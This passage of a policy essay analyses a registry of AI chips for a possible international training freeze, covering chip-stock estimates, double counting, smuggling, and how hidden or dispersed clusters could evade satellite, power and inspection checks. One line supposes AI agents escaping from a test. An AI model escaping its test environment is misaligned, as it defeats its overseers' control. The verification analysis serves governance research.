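Beijing's public position is harder to read. Amodei's September essay called for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Asked about it, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together, but he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But the Los Angeles Times reports that President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance, and that the head of the Ministry of State Security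 wants a system for managing AI security risks set up sooner.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips. An inventory would create this difficulty for China because an honest declaration would have to include any H100s bought on the black market, and American officials could use that information to trace the smugglers and block the next shipment. China would probably leave those chips out unless the United States promised an amnesty for everything acquired before the baseline date.

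American reluctance is also partly rational. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and it accepts that a joint agreement would give up the American lead. A president who values that lead above all will see little reason to support an agreement that ends it.

Advocates reply that governments should prepare before they agree to a freeze. MIRI argues that delay makes verification harder, since hardware may spread and supply chains may become less concentrated, and that leaders who do become alarmed will need measures ready to adopt. This argument is stronger for less burdensome measures. A reporting rule like the one Commerce proposed, which would have taken companies little time, is a reasonable precaution even if a freeze is unlikely, but moving every cluster above 16 chips into guarded buildings would be excessive.

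People who think a freeze would be harmful have a further reason to oppose even an inexpensive inventory, because having one ready makes a freeze easier to impose. This argument is coherent, but it is an objection to the freeze itself, so improving the inventory's design would not address it.

### An inventory for transparency only

A government might want an inventory even if it doesn't plan to limit training. It could use one to plan electricity supply, enforce export controls, or know whom to call when AI agents escape from a test. Several of the objections are then much weaker. A crude FLOP threshold does little harm if crossing it triggers only a report. Officials could tolerate missing small clusters, so they would not need to search private buildings for them. An inventory that imposes no limits can't shut newcomers out, although a badly designed one could still burden them.

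The secrecy objection also applies to a transparency scheme without a freeze, and it is stronger there if the list is international. Under a freeze, each state reveals its sites in exchange for evidence that its rivals have stopped training, whereas under a transparency scheme it takes the same risk for information alone, some of which its intelligence services may already have. A purely national register would not require states to reveal their sites to rivals, but it would still create a database that foreign spies would want to steal. The safest version would give the public only totals, keep addresses within one agency, and let military sites report separately.

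Political opposition would probably weaken but not disappear. Trump's argument against slowing AI development doesn't apply to an inventory that leaves development alone, and his administration already wants to know where exported chips go. But opponents may reasonably doubt that the inventory will stay harmless. Congress could bar officials from using it to enforce a limit on training, but a later Congress could repeal that ban and keep the data.

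## How much AI hardware is installed and how precisely it can be counted

Officials who receive declarations of AI chips, whether for a freeze or only for transparency, would want an independent total to compare them with. If outsiders know the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents and owners declare 15 million, about 5 million are unaccounted for. The best public estimates can reveal a gap of that size, but they are far too imprecise to reveal the thousand or so missing chips that would matter under a strict ceiling.

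### The newest estimates

Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that roughly 16 million of these were operating. The January total is probably lower because it stops at an earlier date. The May article puts sales through September 2025 at about 16 million.

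The stock has grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page last updated in November 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Those three months of shipments from one supplier equal a tenth of the entire 2025 total. Across all suppliers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

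The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. As a rough projection, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026 if sales that year are 2.5 times as high, or 60 million if the stock triples again.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an older estimate that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. That estimate covers the period since 2022, so it includes the exceptional surge of 2023. At the newer, slower rate, today's chips would still make up 16% of the stock after two years instead of 9%, which weakens the argument that new chips will soon make the old ones unimportant.

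### How to turn revenue into a number of chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their revenue. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, the calculation for each type of chip is:

number of chips = revenue from AI hardware × share of revenue from that type ÷ average price

Dividing Nvidia's revenue from a generation of chips by their average price gives an estimate of how many it sold. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but each generation's share comes mostly from what its executives tell investors, and the prices come from press reports and analysts. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing products. If 80% of that came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200) at an average of $28,200 each, it sold about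 2.9 million of them. Plausible prices for 2024 range from $25,000 to $32,000, which gives 2.6 to 3.3 million chips.

A computer combines these uncertainties by repeating the calculation many times, each time picking a random value for each input from its range. The middle 90% of the results form the published interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate, so an estimate of 300,000 chips would have a range of about 200,000 to 450,000.

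Counting AMD's AI chips requires first separating their revenue from that of ordinary server processors, because AMD reports the two together. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to guess the AI chips' share of AMD's $3.24 billion in data-centre revenue, which it put at 25% to 40%.

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, so the number can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and perhaps 90% of those went to Google, which suggests Google spent about $12 billion. TPU prices have to be estimated from manufacturing costs. The newest version in the estimate costs around $5,000 to make, so Broadcom would charge about $12,000 if it kept 60% of the price as gross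 profit. The previous version costs Google about $4,100. Google could therefore have bought 1 million of the newest chips or 2.9 million of the older ones with $12 billion, and nobody outside the two companies knows the exact mix.

The estimate for Amazon relies mainly on one sentence in its results for the end of 2025, which said that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". For Huawei, it relies on a comparison of analysts' figures. They broadly agree on 2024 but not on 2025, for which SemiAnalysis, a research firm, projected about 805,000 chips, the bank Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. (Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely within China.)

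### How large the errors have been

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare chance to check this method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was only 2% too low because the Hopper overestimate offset most of the Blackwell underestimate. But a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the estimate of total computing power was 7% too low, a shortfall of roughly 860,000 H100-equivalents.

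This check is also less independent than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a programming error in the Nvidia model, found that the corrected number of Hopper chips was higher than Nvidia's own figure, and raised its price assumptions slightly to bring its estimate down. That was reasonable, but the Hopper figures now agree partly because of this adjustment.

Other corrections were larger. New assumptions about which TPUs Google bought and Broadcom's profit margin raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, though the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%. Amazon's disclosure cut the estimate for Trainium2 from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The earlier figure was extrapolated from satellite images of two large data centres and guesses about their share of Amazon's fleet. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, the correction removed about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly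 4% of the world total.

The Chinese figures are probably the least reliable. For Huawei's 2025 output, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would equal at most about 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below that range. Counting Chinese data centres instead of chips doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the coverage is poor. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

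The total also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, those made by start-ups such as Cerebras, and gaming GPUs. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

An error of about 10% in the world total therefore seems realistic, and a larger one is possible. Ten percent of 20 million is 2 million H100-equivalents, enough to break even a 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling within weeks. A state could in principle leave that much hardware out of its declaration without clearly contradicting public estimates. Estimates based on revenue will never be precise enough to reveal the hardware needed to break MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a thousand H100s could do it, and they make up only 0.005% of the 2025 stock.

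### From chips sold to chips in working order

More chips have been sold than are in use, because some are still in warehouses, in transit or waiting to be wired up, and others have broken down or been thrown away.

Suppliers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the data centre may not switch the chips on until months later. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. If the delay was one quarter, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were not yet operating at the end of 2025. If it was two quarters, the figure was 8 million.

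Failures and retirements matter less so far, because most chips are new. Epoch's estimates don't subtract these losses, but its growth figures can be used to set a rough upper limit on them. If about 13.3 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024, only about 1.7 million were sold earlier. The table covers cases in which 10%, half or all of those older chips have failed or been retired. It leaves out early failures among newer chips.

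| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Short delay, few retired | Middle case | Long delay, many retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Not yet installed | −2.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| Failed or retired | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Installed and working | 17.8 | 15.1 | 10.3 |

The bottom line is the right figure for estimating how much AI work the world could do on that date. For a freeze, however, the baseline should also include uninstalled chips, just as it includes idle ones, and the unsold stock that Nvidia and others hold, which these sales figures leave out. Failed chips would also stay on the list under MIRI's rule for broken chips. The declared total should then be at least 20 million.

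That makes the baseline easier to check in one way, because the most uncertain subtraction is no longer needed. But it also means inspectors who visit only working data centres would miss millions of usable chips.

### Why the unit is disputed

Chip counts depend on what is counted as a chip. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted them separately in his presentation, giving 6 million Blackwell GPUs where most people would count 3 million. A standard rack of 72 GPUs has 144 by his method.

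Converting different chips into H100-equivalents raises more difficult questions. The usual method divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, but chips have different speeds for different number formats. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one and takes more work to process. Most chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the choice of format usually makes no difference to the ratio between two chips. Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese chip, appears to be an exception when compared with Nvidia's older A100:

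| Format | Siyuan 590 (trillion operations per second) | A100 (trillion operations per second) | Siyuan 590 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 512 | 624 | 82% |
| 16-bit | 345 | 312 | 111% |

Cambricon's chip is slower in one format and faster in the other, and neither speed is certain. The 16-bit figure appears in press reports and in a photograph of what is reportedly a slide from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure for its conversions. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, equivalent to either 28,500 or 38,400 H100s, depending on which speed is used.

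As with the revoked American order, whether an owner has to report could depend on the arithmetic format. MIRI's threshold, which uses 16-bit arithmetic, would cover a cluster of 46 Siyuan 590s. If the threshold used 8-bit arithmetic instead, an owner could have 61 without registering.

Peak speed also doesn't measure memory or networking. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100-equivalent. The extra memory helps most with inference, when a chip often waits for data. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

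FLOP/s remains a sensible unit for a limit on training runs, since the limit itself is in FLOP. A rule about inference would need a unit closer to the new index. A register that lists the chip models at each site, and the number of each, would work with either unit. If the parties changed the formula, officials could recalculate the total without sending inspectors out again.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

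Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Another Epoch AI summary puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The difference may be due to double counting. Until April 2026, the ownership data counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which Epoch AI says inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

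A government could therefore learn about most of the stock by questioning five American companies. The other 29% would still be about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese customers, research laboratories and businesses that run their own servers, and is much less well documented. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but outside analysts have to estimate each customer's share, and Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of the other half.

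The leading AI developers mostly use chips that belong to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Computing used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
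| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These developers together used about 6.1 million AI chips, or 38% of the 16 million thought to be operating worldwide. A baseline that covered only them would leave out most of the world's AI chips, including many that could be switched to training.

The OpenAI figure is among the better ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate divides that capacity by the power each type of chip needs once installed. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo on its capacity by OpenAI, which is a rival and therefore not a neutral source.

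The figures also differ in what they include as use. Cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own machines and sell access to them. The estimate for Anthropic includes this computing because Anthropic pays for it. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves it out, and Epoch AI thinks including it could raise that estimate by up to a quarter.

### Counting each chip once

If owners and users both declare their chips, adding up the declarations will count many chips twice. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it. If SpaceXAI declares the chips it owns and Anthropic declares the chips it uses, the total will be about 560,000.

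Longer rental chains are common. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers, so three companies could truthfully report the same chips. Joint ventures between technology companies and investors create further overlap. To avoid double counting, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips under the owner or operator of a cluster, not under its tenants.

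That is a good rule for the total, but a freeze also requires knowing who uses the chips, because the users decide what to train. The simplest solution is a single entry for each group of chips, with separate fields for the owner, the operator, the main users and the address. Users would still file their own lists, and officials would compare those lists with the owners' entries instead of adding them to the total. A mismatch would show that at least one report is wrong, for example if a developer says it rents 200,000 chips from a cloud company that reports renting it 150,000.

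### Which state should declare a foreign-owned site

The same problem arises between countries. Suppose an American company operates a data centre in Malaysia that has 50,000 chips, and a Chinese developer rents them. The world total will include 150,000 chips if Malaysia, the United States and China all declare them, or omit them entirely if each country leaves the job to the others.

Under international law, more than one state can claim authority over a data centre. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States to see how often these claims could overlap. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which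 accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as having AI applications, the American share of investment was 56%.

These percentages are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in 2024, and couldn't identify any operator for projects worth 36% of the total. They also warn that their 5% estimate for Chinese companies' share is probably too low. Still, overlapping claims are common enough that an agreement would have to settle them.

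The host state is the best choice to make the official declaration, because it can admit inspectors and send the police if the operator refuses. The operator's home state could send a list of its companies' foreign sites, which would help reveal any that the host left out. If the host hasn't joined the agreement, the operator's state would have to make the declaration. This might work for an American cloud company in a non-member country, though Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. The company has to cooperate, and the host may object.

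If each country declared the AI hardware it hosts, the United States would have to declare most of the world's total. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggled chips are especially hard to assign to a country.

### What chipmakers' sales records would add

Nvidia knows its own prices and product mix, and its records show how many chips of each model it shipped, to whom and when. If a government obtained those records, along with AMD's, Broadcom's and Amazon's, most of the uncertainty about how many chips were sold outside China would disappear. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains draft additions to the American export rules for an AI chip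 notification requirement.

Officials could then compare shipments with the hardware accounted for. Suppose that sellers' records show 20 million H100-equivalents shipped and owners declare 18.3 million. Another 0.6 million are with server assemblers or in transit, and owners can document that they scrapped 0.7 million. That leaves 0.4 million unexplained. Officials could not detect a gap that small from a revenue-based estimate with a 10% error. With serial numbers, they could also see which customers first received the missing chips and start their inquiries with those customers.

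However, the sellers' records often don't show who ended up with the chips, because many Nvidia chips go to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell them on. Officials would also need those companies' records to find out who bought the servers, and any later resales would appear only in the owners' own books. Sales records also can't show whether a chip still works.

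Delivery records from parts suppliers could provide a second, independent count of AI chips, which need advanced memory and packaging as well as a processor. A chipmaker that bought memory for 1 million chips and reported making 800,000 would have to account for the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much memory and packaging the leading chip designers use, but it builds on the estimates of chip sales, so it is not yet an independent check.

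American officials would most want Huawei's records, but they can't order Huawei to hand them over. China could easily require Huawei to publish its sales. Cambricon, listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, already states in its annual report that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Without similar figures from Huawei, the other parties would have to judge a Chinese declaration against outside estimates that range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips for a single year.

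## Whether undeclared hardware could be found

Sales records can show that chips are missing, but someone would still have to find them. People who disagree about whether a baseline can be complete disagree mainly about how well such a search could work. The best evidence comes from smuggling, because sellers have already lost track of many smuggled chips.

### Chips that have already gone missing

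Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

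Epoch AI separately estimated the number of chips that left legal supply chains and the number that dealers sold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

It collected indictments and investigative reports from 2024 and 2025 on the supply chains. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. The US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

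Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

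The model also accounts for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators detected 25% of the diverted computing power. Dividing the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the cases by 25% would give 1.1 million, but the discounts for false or exaggerated allegations lower the median estimate to about 530,000. The 25% is a guess informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% (10% to 60% in a footnote) and acknowledges that the evidence is too weak to show where in that range the true figure lies.

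The estimate of sales inside China multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, the median estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings for GPU servers that stated the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 GPUs each, though several sellers could be advertising the same chips.

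Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the supply-chain cases. Averaging narrows the interval, so the published range may be narrower than the evidence justifies. Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be.

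Smuggling on this scale shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can escape a government that is trying to control them, but not that they could escape a search by the government of the country where they end up. Reselling the chips is legal within China, and dealers advertise them openly, so Chinese officials could trace many of them by questioning dealers. American officials can't do that and would depend on China to declare what it found.

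### What each method can see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates 11 methods by the size of cluster they could help find, once for a government searching its own territory and once for states checking on each other. The table gives the ratings for checks on another state, which are harder. These ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results.

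| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
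| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Spies and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Payments to owners | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Firmware that reports location | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
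| Sting operations | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these ratings look too high. MIRI rates sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors even for clusters of 16 chips, but as only somewhat useful below 1,000 chips to a government searching at home, even though that government would have better access to the records. It also gives whistleblowers the top rating at every size, but only one or two people may know about a cluster of 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites leave fewer traces partly because they employ fewer people.

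Satellite images would reveal a data centre mainly through its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers or large chillers, though the chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with one stands out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Infrared images have a similar limit, because a small cluster gives off no more heat than many ordinary buildings.

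Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this single analysis. The test shows that a program can detect sites above 10 megawatts, but four misses are too few to show that a better program would fail on smaller ones. The test also covered only data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

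The limit will also shift as chips become more efficient, because satellites and power meters detect energy use, not FLOP. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computers, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At those rates, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028. A freeze on new hardware would stop this shift, but a limit on training runs alone would not.

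Power monitoring also works best for large sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, though a state might be able to generate that much covertly. For sites on the public grid, the draft treaty relies on transmission lines, which are visible from space. Burying them would take a long time, and the construction would be visible too.

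Many other businesses also draw heavy, constant power. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The draft would therefore have inspectors visit every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters. This is feasible for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though that is probably an undercount. For sites with about 1,000 chips, there could be as many as 30,000 data centres, not counting other buildings that use as much electricity.

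Inspections can confirm or dispel suspicions about a site of almost any size, because racks of AI servers are unmistakable from inside. But inspectors need to know where to look. At the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspecting 2,000 suspicious buildings in one country would take a century. Advance notice makes visits less reliable. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that smugglers had deceived inspectors who announced their visits. Undeclared chips could also be inside a declared data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the design of each one for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

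Sales and customs records can reveal missing chips at any scale, as the comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's site count shows, but they give only the number missing, not the location. Data centres also need many other specialised components, and the suppliers of those components may know about a site that the chip seller doesn't.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. That seems too confident, because a company known to own chips can keep them at an unknown site, and a 10% error in the world total would be about 2 million H100-equivalents.

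### Surveys from public sources

Epoch AI, which has no official powers, has also searched for large data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers search satellite images, building permits and other local documents, then put the sites they find on a public map. By November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

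The project concentrated on the largest sites and did not try to find everything, so the 15% is not a detection rate. A government with access to company records would do much better. But the sites on the map were the easiest to find, and few of their owners were trying to hide them. Epoch AI says that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Clymer's program identified every site above 10 megawatts, but recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than deciding which of a country's buildings to examine.

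After finding a site, the researchers count and measure the fans on its cooling equipment to estimate its power use. The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on fan speed. If the Omaha estimate were based only on cooling, the site could hold from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Its owner could then leave 100,000 out of a declaration, and the images would not reveal the omission.

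Other evidence narrows the range. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, a mix of tents, leased halls and conventional buildings, the researchers combined images with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. For xAI's Colossus 2, they relied partly on Elon Musk's tweets. Neither kind of evidence would be available for a secret military project. Even for known sites, the researchers often can't tell who uses the chips, and they label their guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site "speculative".

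*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as one independent check among several in future AI agreements. This role is sensible because the images are useful for exposing a false claim that a huge site is empty or unfinished, but much less useful for counting the chips inside it.

### What a gap of 1% could do

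Even if searchers found 99% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were operating at the end of 2025, 160,000 would remain hidden. If these were all in one cluster and each did 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, which is about what MIRI assumes for efficient 8-bit training, together they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The last column uses the more cautious assumption of 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

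| Ceiling on one run | Time at 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip | Time at 40% of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 72 days | 181 days |

Finding 99% of the hardware would therefore not be enough to enforce any of these ceilings if the last 1% were all in one place. But 160,000 chips would be difficult to keep together in secret, because they would need roughly 160 to 210 megawatts. Satellites can detect far smaller sites when nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule out that it could be done.

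Undeclared chips are also likely to be scattered among many owners. One Chinese dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and other dealers sold only dozens a month. A company with 250 H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶. The small orders common on the black market could therefore be enough to break MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not a ceiling of 10²⁶, unless somebody can make chips from many orders work together.

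### Whether scattered chips can train one model

Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging the changes each has made to its copy of the parameters. Within a data centre this takes little time because the links are very fast. Over longer distances, the exchange may take longer than the computing.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters is trained at several sites with 1,000 H100s each. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes to its parameters is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed at which MIRI's draft starts to treat separate machines as one cluster. The chips spend more than 90% of the time waiting if they compute for six seconds between exchanges, but only about 10% if they compute for 600 seconds.

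Less frequent exchanges let the copies drift apart, so each FLOP improves the model less. The size of this loss is crucial for a baseline because a cheat has to build a conspicuous cluster only if the loss is large. If it is small, 160 sites with 1,000 chips each could do nearly the same work as the single cluster in the table above, and each site would draw only about a megawatt.

Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow network links among the trends that will make any ceiling harder to enforce, because it lets a forbidden run use dispersed hardware, even consumer GPUs. MIRI's draft would restrict research that endangers verification, which could presumably include work on better distributed training methods. This restriction would keep searches for undeclared hardware useful only if researchers had not already solved the problem of training over slow links.

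Dispersing the chips has disadvantages for the cheat as well. If each of 160 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them would escape is

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 4%

The 2% figure is invented, and discoveries may not be independent, because finding one site might expose the others through shared staff, suppliers or network traffic. In the example with less frequent exchanges, every site would send 200 gigabytes about every 11 minutes, day and night. But a well-run project might keep the staff at each site from knowing about the others, in which case inspectors who found one site would still have to look for the other 159.

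### How likely a secret project is to be caught

*Plan A*, AI Futures Project's detailed scenario for a verified deal between the United States and China, gives the most specific estimates. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. The range equals 16,000 to 224,000 of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

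Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and customer records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan's related claim that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures come from one group's modelling, so they don't corroborate each other. The group says that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that its uncertainty remains substantial.

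AI Futures Project's numbers are close to Koopmanschap and Barten's, although it sounds much more optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would be 0.06% to 0.6% of the 2025 stock. That mostly falls within the range that AI Futures Project thinks China could divert. They disagree mainly about how much a gap of that size matters.

Plan A lets legal projects keep growing, so a secret project would fall further behind than under a freeze. Having less computing power might still slow it less than proportionally. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow AI-driven progress in AI about sixfold (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

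These figures don't give the chance of discovering a secret project once it is running, which also depends on how long it runs. Suppose the chance is 10% a month. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then have about a 37% chance of finishing undetected, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly finish. (In practice the cluster would have to exist for months before either run, which gives searchers more time.) A mediocre search can therefore support a high ceiling on training compute, but a low ceiling requires finding the cluster before anyone switches it on.

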